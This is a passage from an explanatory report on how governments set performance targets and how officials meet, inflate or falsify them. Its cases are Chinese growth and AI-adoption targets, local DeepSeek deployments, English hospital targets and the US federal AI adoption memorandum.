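If the township grows by 11 percent, it comfortably beats the national target but falls 35 million yuan short of its own target. Its leaders then face the same choice as Soviet managers.

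Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Taming Cycles*, give two reasons for the margins. A province that asks its cities for 12 percent will probably still reach 10 percent if some of them fail, so the margin acts as insurance. It also pushes subordinates to do more.

Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which *k* equally able officials compete for one promotion worth *V*, and effort *x* lowers each official's payoff by *cx*²/2. Each has a 1/*k* chance of winning, so competing is worthwhile only if *V*/*k* is at least *cx*²/2. The most effort a superior can get from each official is therefore *x* = √(2*V*/*kc*). With *V* = 100 and *c* = 1, that is about 2.5 units in a contest among 31 officials and 4.5 in a contest among 10. China has 31 provinces, but a province has only 10 or 11 cities on average. City leaders therefore have better odds of promotion than provincial leaders,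 and their superiors can set higher targets before the city leaders give up.

Provinces with more cities tend to set lower targets, which gives the model some support. Li and colleagues also considered whether lower officials raise targets to advertise their region's potential or to show loyalty, but found that both explanations conflict with some of the patterns. In their model, an official who faces an impossible target stops trying. The model leaves out the possibility that officials falsify the figures instead.

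Chang and colleagues found a ratchet effect in which local governments raised their targets quickly during booms but lowered them cautiously in slowdowns. Local targets therefore stayed ambitious as growth slowed after 2010.

The margins shrank after May 2014, when China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke of a "New Normal" of modest growth and the Party began to play down growth in evaluations. In 2012 every province set a target above the national one, but by 2016 only 84 percent did. Much of the margin had evidently been local leaders' response to what their superiors wanted.

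### Benign and pernicious gaming

Officials can make results look better in many ways, some far more harmful than others. In *Pernicious Manipulation of Performance Measures in China's Cadre Evaluation System*, Gao (2015) distinguishes *benign* gaming from *pernicious* gaming, in which officials sacrifice the public interest to meet a target.

Gao blames pernicious gaming on the combination of top-down targets that demand results and large rewards for meeting them. A local leader who has little say in setting a target but much to lose by missing it is under heavy pressure to misrepresent performance. Gao found that the system in practice compelled officials to do so even when they knew it harmed the public.

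The distinction helps in assessing cases publicised by the Party's anti-corruption body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s anti-graft watchdog calls out local governments for ‘diseases’ of bogus businesses*, officials in Qiqihar set a hard target for "likes" on social media posts and required at least 10 percent of the population to take part. Hospitals and schools made their staff document their likes. This wasted working time and made the posts look popular, but it probably did little further harm. The commission also criticised more than 600 village libraries in Liaoning province that residents hardly used. These are closer to the pernicious end because they used public money that could have paid for something else, although no one needed to lie about how many libraries existed.

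### Measuring the exaggeration

A gap between a report and reality is hard to measure when only the report exists, so researchers have looked for other figures that should move with economic output but attract less political attention.

In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) subtracted each province's growth in electricity consumption from its reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), using data on 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009. Wallace then compared this difference in ordinary years with the difference in years in which the province's Party secretary or governor changed, when promotions were at stake and new leaders wanted to make an impression.

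In years of turnover, the difference was about 1 percentage point higher. The estimate stayed between 0.9 and 1.02 points when Wallace controlled for industrial growth, income and the size of the service sector, which uses less electricity. Quarterly data gave an increase of between 1 and a little over 1.5 points.

The annual estimates are only borderline statistically significant, and Wallace could not tell whether outgoing or incoming leaders were responsible. Politics can also distort electricity figures, as it did around 2000, when mines that the government had ordered to close kept producing unreported coal. The timing is still hard to explain innocently, since a change of governor should not make an economy need less power.

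Satellite images of lights at night show a similar pattern in cities. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Career Incentives, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, compared cities' official growth with the growth that their lights predicted. Exaggeration increased over a top leader's first term and peaked in its last year. It was also greater when the leader's rivals were doing well, especially rivals in cities with similar economies. An earlier version, *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, describes rivals as reinforcing each other's exaggeration, much as Soviet managers may have copied their neighbours' padding.

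Xu and colleagues also found that leaders limited their exaggeration because a high figure this year would bring a higher target next year, and because they could sometimes blame their predecessors for poor results. The first reason, known as the ratchet effect, encouraged Soviet managers to hide what they could produce, but it seems to have made the Chinese reports somewhat more honest.

Some of the late-term surge may be real. *Capability and Opportunism* (Xi, Yao and Zhang, 2018) covers 308 cities from 1994 to 2011 and finds that growth rose by 0.5 percentage points with each year closer to the next national Party congress. A city official's chance of promotion rose from about 9 percent in the first year of the five-year cycle to 25 percent in the last. Public spending followed the same cycle, which suggests that leaders were stimulating their economies as well as adjusting reports. The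 surge was steep under the less capable half of leaders and insignificant under the more capable half. The study covers only a few congresses and cannot fully separate their effect from national booms that coincided with them.

Chinese provincial growth reports cluster in the same way as the Soviet reports. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes a working paper in which very few provinces reported growth below their target and many reported growth just above it. As the article notes, officials could have produced that pattern by working harder or by altering figures.

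Officials in at least one province, Liaoning, altered their economic figures. In January 2017 its governor, Chen Qiufa, admitted that the figures for 2011 to 2014 had been inflated. Caixin Global's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017) quotes Chen as saying that cities and counties had commonly fabricated fiscal data, and had done so for a long time.

### The Great Leap Forward

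False reports in China had their worst consequences long before modern growth targets. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise farm and industrial output. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, which the Party's newspaper celebrated. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that the reports overstated national grain output by 88 percent in 1958 and 59 percent in 1959.

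The state then collected grain based on those reports. It required officials to buy 80 to 90 percent of whatever a locality produced beyond its needs. Suppose a village harvests 100 tonnes and needs 80. At a rate of 85 percent, the state takes 17 of the 20 spare tonnes and leaves 83. If the village's officials report 150 tonnes, the village appears to have 70 spare tonnes, and the state takes 59.5. That leaves the village 40.5 tonnes, about half of what it needs.

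The actual increase in collection was smaller than in this example but still disastrous. Between 1957 and 1959, the amount of grain the state collected rose by 40 percent while output fell by 13 percent. When officials could not find the grain they had reported, they accused farmers of hiding it and searched their homes. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed about 30 million people.

A false report is far more dangerous when superiors act on it. In China, each tonne falsely reported increased the amount that officials had to take from farmers. In the Soviet meat campaign, by contrast, Harrison thought that lying may have done less harm than honest obedience, because a false delivery left an animal alive.

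He and Wu studied why some counties went further than others. In 1957 the Party began purging people it labelled "rightists", including many local officials who had criticised its policies. Using records from about 1,400 counties, He and Wu found that having 226 victims rather than 55 raised the probability that collection left people with less than 165 kilograms of grain a year, roughly subsistence, by 11 percentage points. It also raised famine mortality by about 8 percent. Officials in counties with more victims were more likely to exaggerate harvests, and exaggerated them by more.

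To check whether the purge was the cause, He and Wu compared counties that the Party's army had occupied slightly earlier in the civil war with those it had occupied slightly later. The counties occupied later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality. The evidence suggests that fear, as well as ambition, makes officials overstate results, although an 8 percent increase explains only a small part of such a large famine.

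The evidence about ambition is weaker than it once seemed. In 2011 James Kung and Shuo Chen argued that career incentives had driven excessive grain collection. The Party's Central Committee has full members and lower-ranking alternates, and they reported that provinces run by alternates, who could still gain full membership, took more grain. But the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared only leaders ranked close to the line between the two groups and found a difference in grain collection three times as large as the average difference. That result favours the career explanation, but it needs independent confirmation because Kung also co-wrote the 2011 article.

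### Does growth win promotion?

Much of the theory assumes that superiors reward growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou reported in 2005 that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. Zhou also co-authored the contest model, and its estimates likewise show the chance of promotion rising with growth.

Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in 2012. They studied how Central Committee members were ranked and found no evidence that economic growth won them higher rank. Political connections, education and revenue collection mattered more. Su and Tao (2024), in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, offer a reason: leaders who must survive political struggles need loyal followers, and the most competent official may not be the most loyal. *Does performance competition impact China's leadership behaviour?* uses local budget data from 2000 to 2015 and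 finds no significant effect of competition for promotion on leaders' efforts.

Some of the disagreement may come from studying different levels of government. A county can rank its townships by output, while membership of the Central Committee is contested in national politics. Another part concerns what superiors can observe. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, found that mayors' own reports of how well they enforced the one-child policy predicted promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. Xu and colleagues similarly found that leaders who exaggerated growth were more likely to be promoted. A correlation between reported results and promotion therefore doesn't show that the system selects the officials who perform best.

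Wallace suggests that even if growth is a secondary factor in promotion, ambitious officials may manipulate growth figures to make sure they have done everything they can to advance. The false figures might mislead Beijing even if they don't help anyone get promoted.

### Real growth and its cost

Evidence suggests that the targets produced some real growth, not just growth on paper. Li and colleagues found that higher targets went with higher growth in both provinces and cities, and that higher provincial targets also went with greater electricity use. They think many accusations of deliberate falsification are probably misplaced, and cite research suggesting that China's growth may even have been understated. Wallace notes that a 2004 economic census found that provincial growth figures broadly matched real development, though scholars debate whether the provinces' errors happened to cancel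 out.

Falsification and effort can also vary separately. In the model in Ni and Jiang's *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (2024), politicians choose how much to falsify and how much effort to make. Using data from 287 cities, Ni and Jiang found that younger leaders delivered more real growth.

There is also a strong case that the evaluation system gives the centre control over policy. The centre made family planning a veto target, and local officials enforced it across the country, often against villagers' wishes. Qi, Shi and Wang (2021), in *The over-cascading system of cadre evaluation and China's authoritarian resilience*, list data fabrication, gaming and collusion among the system's defects, but count the system among the key reasons for the Party's durability.

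Whether a target is beneficial depends on what officials do to reach it. Chang and colleagues found that provinces increased infrastructure investment by about 0.4 percent of GDP for each percentage point their growth fell below target. After 2010, each percentage point a city fell short was associated with additional local government debt of 0.76 percent of GDP. The researchers calculate that these shortfalls added debt equal to 14 percent of GDP between 2011 and 2019.

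Unlike invented output, roads and buildings are real, but constructing them can still raise the measured result without a matching gain for anyone. Between 2002 and 2008, an extra percentage point of provincial GDP growth went with 1.8 points more revenue growth at listed companies and 0.9 points more growth in retail sales. Between 2011 and 2019, there was effectively no link with either. Chang and colleagues credit the interventions with smoothing the economy's ups and downs, but by the later period GDP growth had become a poor guide to how companies and households were doing.

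A regulator or head office that looked only for false figures would miss projects that are real but unneeded. When a Soviet factory padded its reports, its deliveries did not match them, but a Chinese city that built an unneeded road could show an inspector the road.

### The 2026 campaign

The Party has acknowledged these problems, and in 2026 it ran a campaign to teach its officials a "correct view of political performance". *Just how far are China's local officials going* (Wei, 2026) describes three cases that the campaign's working group and the discipline commission published in late June.

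In the largest, Nanning, the capital of the Guangxi region, inflated its 2024 revenue by 2.83 billion yuan, or about $417 million. The city had earlier given 15 plots of land to three state-owned companies for free. Officials then valued the plots at between 840,000 yuan and 500 million yuan, and the companies paid the city "land allocation fees". The finance department recorded the payments as revenue and returned the money to the companies as compensation for expropriated land. Officials used one plot this way as many as 18 times.

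The method resembles that of the Soviet farms that repeatedly counted the same butter towards their plans. Money did reach the city's accounts, so an auditor who checked only the receipts would have found a payment behind each one. To detect the fraud, the auditor would also have had to trace the money back out of the accounts.

In Gansu province, officials in a district of Jiuquan described a landscaping project as flood and pollution control to obtain 55.95 million yuan from special treasury bonds. The remaining case, from Zhejiang, concerned hidden government debt. The authorities chose all three as examples, so they show which practices Beijing wanted to discourage but are weak evidence of how common those practices are.

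The campaign also covers the burden that targets place on the lowest officials, who have to document everything their superiors count. At a meeting on 10 July, Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership, called for combining the campaign with efforts to reduce pointless formalities, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls for deepened efforts to curb pointless formalities* (2026). Officials at the meeting criticised the pursuit of quick payoffs and new officials who disown their predecessors' commitments. They also called for more instruction on performance after leadership reshuffles, when Wallace had found that reported growth diverged from electricity use.

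## How China's AI targets become local deployments

In August 2025 China's central government gave this hierarchy new targets, this time for AI. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions, a policy directive, to every provincial government and central ministry. The directive aims to spread AI through six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new-generation intelligent terminals and agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

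Terminals are devices with AI built in, such as connected cars, AI phones, robots, smart home appliances and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the work, and each region adapts it to local conditions. AI Plus mandates 70 percent adoption by a deadline, but the State Council did not explain what the 70 percent is a percentage of.

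### Seventy percent of what

The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) applies its 70% target to "applications such as new-generation intelligent terminals and agents", but does not say whether this is a share of people, households, companies or devices. Many readers assumed, without support from the Chinese text, that it meant people. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, for example, predicted that AI tools would become daily necessities for "over 70% of people in China".

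Other readers interpreted the targets differently. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in China's official science newspaper, took the target to mean 70 percent adoption of AI applications in the six fields. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, understood the 2030 target as deployment across 90 percent of large parts of the economy.

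If the target referred to people, China would already be more than halfway to meeting it. According to China Innovation Watch, an official survey found that 602 million people, 42.8 percent of the population, had used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025. But that figure includes people who tried a chatbot once, and it omits people who have AI in their car or watch but never used a generative product.

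Whether a place meets its AI target can depend on the choice of denominator. Suppose a town has 1,000 phones, none of them with AI. During the year residents replace 250 of them, and 180 of the new ones have AI features. AI phones then make up 72 percent of the year's sales but only 18 percent of the phones in use. If half of their owners never use the AI features, only 9 percent of the town's phones are used for AI. An official could still truthfully report 72 percent and claim to have met the target.

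China's planners have defined such rates for 5G. An official annex of 5G targets, *关键任务指标* ("key task indicators"), sets a goal of 85 percent for personal 5G use, defined as the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population. Only people whose phones actually use the 5G network count as users. For industry, the rate is the share of large and medium-sized firms that use 5G in their operations.

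The United States Studies Centre noted that AI Plus came without guidance on measurement, but argued that the tight deadline would push institutions to start AI projects at once. Arcesati similarly treats the percentages as signals of where Beijing wants cadres and companies to focus. On this view, the missing definition does little harm because nobody will hold an official to the exact figure. But officials who want credit for following the signal still need something to show their superiors.

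China Electronics News reported in May 2026 that several ministries had introduced a national standard that defines AI terminals, sorts them into grades and sets out how to test them. The standard helps to settle which devices count, but it doesn't define the total they are measured against.

The industry is still arguing about what to count when measuring the use of AI agents. Robin Li, the founder of the technology company Baidu, has proposed counting the agents that do work for people each day instead of tokens or users, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). This would be a closer measure of finished work, though an agent can be active all day without producing anything useful.

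Even a better usage metric would not show whether AI Plus achieves its economic purpose. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* found no Chinese policy with clear targets or measures for AI's contribution to growth, and noted that no country has an accepted way to calculate it.

### What local governments count instead

Chongqing, a municipality with the rank of a province, responded to the national target by raising it. In December 2025, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) promised a rate above 70 percent by 2026, a year earlier than the national target, and above 80 percent by 2027, ten points higher than the national target. Provinces used to add similar margins to growth targets.

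The city's next plan, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), adopts the national target of 90 percent for 2030 but has only a dash in the column for the 2025 level. Chongqing still had no published baseline seven months after it promised to pass 70 percent within about a year. The plan classes the target as "anticipatory" and not binding, and says the city will build a statistical system for AI in line with national arrangements.

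The same table does give starting points for things that the city can easily count:

| Indicator in Chongqing's plan | 2025 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI terminals, agents and similar applications | – | 90% |
| High-quality datasets | 85 | 5,000 |
| Comprehensive "AI Plus" scenarios, or model uses | 30 | 200 |
| AI companies | 392 | 1,000 |

Chongqing also plans 50 AI "future schools", 30 "future hospitals" and 15 "future nursing homes". Other cities set similar goals. Lu (2026) reports in *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展* that Beijing wants 100 industrial datasets and 100 advanced industrial agents by 2028.

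These projects may well be useful, and a city needs some way to check its progress. But officials may favour what visitors can see, as with the wastewater plants that Leng studied. A bureau can get closer to 5,000 datasets by splitting a large one into ten, and a hospital can qualify as a "future hospital" even if its doctors ignore the software. Whether either happens in Chongqing will depend on how strictly the city checks the datasets and hospitals it counts.

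In May 2026 the Baotou Municipal Government's *包头市“人工智能+”行动实施方案（2026—2028年）* (2026) cited both the State Council's opinions and the plan of its region, Inner Mongolia. The city then passed its own plan down to its counties and districts.

### The rush to install DeepSeek

Local governments began competing over AI before the 2025 targets existed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download and run. Officials soon told their staff to use it.

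In Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, Party chief An Wei urged senior officials to study models such as DeepSeek and make full use of AI in decisions and analysis, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*. The city's political research office gave its cadres a training manual. The day after Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder and other entrepreneurs, cadres in Laibin, in the Guangxi region, were told to "proactively embrace" new technologies and apply AI to their decisions. Foshan, in Guangdong province, added DeepSeek to its online government services.

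In The Star's account, none of these instructions contained a quota. They also came six months before the State Council set its 70 percent target, so the target cannot have caused the rush. "AI Plus" had been a national slogan since 2024, and local leaders could see what Beijing wanted without a numerical target.

Some local governments clearly cared about being first. On 10 February, Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reported that Longgang district was the first government body in Shenzhen to install DeepSeek-R1. Six days later Shenzhen launched it for all city agencies, and EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025) called Shenzhen the first city in Guangdong to do so. Guangzhou, the provincial capital, put DeepSeek on its government network at about the same time, according to 新华报业网's *Govt bodies seek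 deep integration with AI tech*.

The most cited count appears in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). According to the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March. *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策* (Li, Ruan and Wu) reports more than 100 "government units" connected to it. The two figures are hard to compare because a city government may contain dozens of units. Both measure installations, not how many officials used the model.

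### From announcement to benefit

The table separates four stages for three of the cities that Thome describes.

| City | Announcement | Installation | Use | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Round-the-clock advice for residents and data analysis for officials | Live for all city agencies from 16 February 2025, with staff training | No figures | No measurement |
| Guiyang | A chatbot, a smarter city hotline and AI-assisted emergency dispatch | First systems in place by March 2025 | No figures | An official's claim that first-aid advice could help save lives |
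| Beijing | An "AI civil servant" that helps businesses to register and fill in forms | Live from 4 March 2025 | No figures | No measurement |

The evidence that the systems were installed is fairly good, since the cities named specific systems and gave dates. The empty columns do not show that the systems went unused, because Thome wrote within weeks of their launch, too early for a serious evaluation. To complete the table, Guiyang could publish the time from emergency call to dispatch before and after the change, and Shenzhen could publish how many officials use the model each week and for what.

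Thome found no widespread reports of failures in these services. That may mean they worked well, or that few people relied on them. Shenzhen kept a professional team available 24 hours a day alongside the AI. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the work the AI does.

Li, Ruan and Wu, who work for a research institute linked to the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, are more critical. They describe local governments installing DeepSeek because others had. Some governments spent heavily on computing equipment before working out what they needed, and a few publicly exaggerated their achievements. In one approval system, AI greatly shortened some steps, but the office had to add staff to check its output, and total costs rose.

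However, they name none of these places and give no figures. Their article ends by promoting their institute's own AI customer service system, so they have a reason to criticise careless installations of a free model. Yuan Yue, the chairman of a data company, made a similar complaint in remarks published by Peking University (2025). Yuan warned against systems that are "heavy on systems, light on application" and criticised the inefficiency of "city brain" projects, which combine a city's data in one control system. But Yuan also wanted governments to create a dedicated budget for data and algorithms.

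The evidence of idle equipment is somewhat stronger than that of idle chatbots. Thome cites reporting that Chinese governments and companies, including one that makes the flavouring MSG, announced more than 500 new data centres in the two years after February 2022. According to that reporting, at least 150 were finished by the end of 2024, and many of the centres were unused.

In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the analyst Kendra Schaefer says that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without regard to demand. Schaefer puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure is low mainly because state companies and agencies prefer to run their own servers, so it does not mean that 72 percent of China's machines are idle.

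The evidence that government AI models are deployed for show is anecdotal. No public audit appears to have compared the number of installed systems with the number in regular use. None of the three cases of official misconduct that the authorities publicised in June 2026 concerned AI.

### The October 2025 guidelines

Central agencies did warn of such waste in the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (October 2025), which cover government departments at every level. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published them with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which coordinates AI Plus.

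Most of the document encourages adoption. It suggests 13 uses, from answering residents' questions and drafting documents to predicting disasters, and it encourages departments to explore agents. But it also tells them to guard against *digital formalism*, the authorities' term for digital tools that officials build or use for show, at a cost to the people below them. Departments should avoid five things:

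- chasing technological leadership or new concepts blindly;
- redundant or ineffective construction;
- building without prior review or later management;
- forced or ineffective use;
- collecting the same data repeatedly.

The rules on construction allow provinces to set up models and computing power centrally and share them with lower governments. Cities must follow their province's requirements. Counties and townships should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them rather than build their own. They may still create applications on top of the shared model, so a county can try a new hotline service without buying servers or training a model.

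The guidelines are less clear about how to detect violations. They call for monitoring, user feedback and performance evaluations, but they do not define "ineffective" or "forced" use, set no penalties for either, and leave the standards for judging effectiveness to later work. They also suggest that governments pay private operators according to usage. Governments would then avoid paying for systems nobody uses, but operators would have a reason to welcome queries made only to raise usage.

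The warning shows that two powerful agencies considered the risk of systems built for show worth mentioning, and the NDRC had no obvious interest in embarrassing its own campaign. But the wording was partly routine, so it is not necessarily an official admission that many local systems were for show. The guidelines refer departments to two existing sets of rules against formalism, which Zhan, Ma and Sun (2026), in *技术、制度与文化*, date to December 2023 and August 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

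Suppose the agencies would include such a warning 90 percent of the time if symbolic deployment were common and, because the phrase had become standard, 60 percent of the time if it were rare. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the probability that it is common from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent. These percentages are invented, but a warning that officials would probably include even if symbolic deployment were rare is weak evidence that it is common.

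The rule against county models is stronger evidence, because agencies have less reason to forbid something that nobody is doing or planning. But they may also have forbidden county models because separate models are harder to secure and computing power is scarce. The document doesn't name any county that built a useless model or estimate how many did.

The pressure to adopt AI continued after the warning. In March 2026 the government's annual work report promised to expand AI Plus and speed up the use of terminals and agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Local officials therefore have to demonstrate rapid progress while avoiding projects that seem to be just for show.

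### Digital formalism in a Hubei township

The best direct evidence of how this pressure reaches the lowest officials comes from research on older digital tools. Zhan and colleagues studied a township they call ZS, in southwestern Hubei province. They read local documents, watched officials at work and interviewed 17 people, ten of them village cadres.

Some village cadres had five government apps and 26 work chat groups on their phones. Several apps required a daily login and awarded points for study, and the points counted towards performance reviews. Cadres had to reply "received" to notices, and they photographed safety inspections and visits to residents as proof. One interviewee said that departments whose social media accounts had posted too little forwarded notices from above to raise their ranking.

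In another case, higher officials wanted real-time environmental data from a township but supplied neither instruments nor training. According to an interviewee, the township sent estimates instead. The officials received a complete stream of data and could not have told from the data alone that the figures weren't measurements.

Interviewees also described residents' requests that got an instant reply but no solution. One said the official completion rate might exceed 90 percent while fewer than 60 percent of residents were satisfied. These figures are one person's estimates, not survey results.

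The township later closed 14 of the 26 chat groups, banned non-urgent messages at certain hours and stopped ranking staff by app points. It also cut the weight of digital indicators in performance reviews from 45 to 30 percent and added measures of residents' satisfaction and of problems solved.

A change of that size can change which cadre ranks higher. Suppose one cadre scores 100 on digital activity and 40 on everything else, while another scores 60 and 70. The first cadre wins by 67 points to 65.5 if digital activity counts for 45 percent of the total, but loses by 58 to 67 if it counts for 30 percent. The lower weight helps only if "everything else" measures real work, and officials can also manipulate a satisfaction score once it becomes a target.

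Zhan and colleagues report that the reforms made work more efficient and increased residents' trust, but give no before-and-after measurements. They chose the township partly for their good relations with it and partly because it had both active digital projects and problems with formalism. Their study therefore shows in detail how digital formalism works, but not how common it is. It also concerns apps and chat groups, not large AI models. Cadres who had to use an AI model every day would face similar incentives, although a tool that wrote their required reports might reduce the burden.

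### Services that improved

Digital tools have saved some local officials time. Chen (2025), in *Formalism eased for grassroots authorities*, describes a township employee in Cili county, Hunan province, who produced a report on population changes in about two minutes. Two years earlier, such a report took most of a day because the employee had to contact 19 villages one by one and check the figures by hand. A county official said the platform saves village officials about six days of work a month.

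In Jingmen, a city in Hubei, departments that want villages or communities to take on a task must first apply through a digital platform. They have to explain what they will do themselves and what support they will provide, and the city rejects applications that leave this out. The number of tasks has since fallen by 30 percent.

These figures come from officials who run or benefit from the systems, and the state-owned *China Daily* published them in an article about the success of a national campaign. Still, time saved on a specific task is much better evidence than the number of systems installed, and an outsider could check it by timing the task. Neither example clearly depends on AI. Cili's platform saves time because it holds shared, current data, and Jingmen's saves time because it lets the city refuse work.

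### Is duplication a fair price for speed?

A defender of the DeepSeek rush could accept most of the criticism and still think the rush was worthwhile. In Singer's account of how China spread internet services in the 2010s, the central government signalled what it wanted, local governments and private investors supplied projects and money, many projects failed, some succeeded, and the economy grew. Nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will work, so a government that waited for proof might waste less but learn more slowly.

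Solar power is a good example for this side. Wallace, who had earlier compared provinces' reported growth with their electricity use, notes in the DigiChina forum that China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years. Wallace calls the green technology boom "a huge mess that just might save the world".

Whether duplicated spending pays off depends on whether local governments try different things and report the results accurately. Suppose 20 counties each spend 1 million yuan on a different AI service. Eighteen fail, and two would save any county 1 million yuan a year. If all 20 counties then copy both successes at little cost, they save 40 million yuan a year after spending 20 million. If all 20 instead buy the same chatbot, they spend 20 million to learn little more than one county could have learned for 1 million. If counties report the 18 failures as successes, others will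 copy those too.

Li, Ruan and Wu describe governments that installed DeepSeek because others had, which is closer to the second case. But DeepSeek's model was free to download, so a city with spare computing power could test it cheaply, and some cities did try different uses. The October guidelines arguably keep the useful part of the competition by letting counties develop their own applications while sharing models and machines, but they do much less to make officials report failures.

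Singer doubts that the old approach will work as well for AI. Mobile payments already worked when China spread them, and companies needed money mostly to find customers. A hospital needs months or years to fit AI to its procedures and existing systems. Private funding for that work was also scarce, as venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025. Solar panels have a further advantage over office software because a meter records how much electricity they deliver.

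## How AI adoption orders work in the United States and British governments

Soviet managers and Chinese cadres reported to governments that faced neither a free press nor contested elections. England had both in the early 2000s, and its government ran hospitals by targets so strictly that critics compared the system to Soviet planning. English hospitals therefore help show whether false reporting happens only in one-party states.

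### English hospitals under "targets and terror"

From 2001 the government gave each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) a public rating of zero to three stars. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Managers who missed the targets risked dismissal, while those who did well gained more freedom from central control.

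The reported share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, asked how much of this improvement was real.

Some reported ambulance response times were false. An official study found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to under eight minutes. Their records showed a spike in arrivals at eight minutes, whereas accurate records would show arrivals tailing off unevenly from one minute to the next. The spike was much like the clustering of Soviet reports at 100 percent of the plan. Services also differed in which emergency calls they classed as life-threatening, with some including fewer than 10 percent and others more than 50 percent.

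Hospitals also met targets without falsifying figures. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them within four hours. Others cancelled operations during the period when the government measured waits. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this kind of neglect when only one of two essential tasks counts toward a target.

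Patient surveys give some idea of how much hospitals exaggerated. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said the same. Patients may misremember or start counting earlier, so falsification may not explain the whole gap. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so by the patients' account the service had improved, although hospitals overstated how good it was.

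### The comparison with Scotland

*Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared waiting times for planned operations in England with those in Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not adopt England's regime.

The method subtracts Scotland's change from England's. Suppose the share of patients waiting more than six months falls from 30 to 20 percent in England and from 20 to 17 percent in Scotland. England's fall is 7 points larger, and those 7 points are the estimated effect of the English policy. The estimate is valid only if the two countries would have followed the same trend without the policy, as they did before 2000.

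The actual difference was between 6 and 9 points, depending on the data. The policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20 percent and the share waiting more than a year by about 60 percent. The falls appeared in hospital admission records as well as in the government's published waiting lists. When the researchers allowed for health spending, the estimated effects on the shorter waits shrank, but all the estimates remained significant. Allowing for staffing reduced the estimates further, but they still favoured England.

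Scotland's published figures were also misleading because they left out patients whose treatment had been deferred. An average of 0.1 percent of patients had waited a year or more according to those figures, compared with 11.7 percent when deferred patients were included. Scotland guaranteed treatment within 12 months but did little to punish hospitals that missed that target, so even a weakly enforced target may have encouraged officials to publish the more flattering number.

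Propper and colleagues could not separate the effect of the targets from that of the threats behind them, or measure what hospitals neglected. Later research is fairly reassuring about patients' health. According to OHE (2016), a follow-up paper found that quality of care had not suffered, as measured by mortality and readmissions. A study of the four-hour target, whose abstract appears in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced mortality by 14 percent. The target also led doctors to admit more patients for costly inpatient care.

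Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes research by Marques and colleagues, which found that official waits dropped sharply between 2006 and 2009 but total waits did not fall. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. Propper's team measured only the wait after patients joined the list, so their method could not have detected such a shift.

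### What the White House orders

The main American order to adopt AI is M-25-21, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent to federal agencies in April 2025. The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells agencies to "lean forward on adopting" AI but sets no quota for queries, users or projects. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration and kept much of its structure.

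Each large agency had 180 days to write a public AI strategy that lists the agency's most important AI uses and its plans for data, staff and computing. Every agency had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

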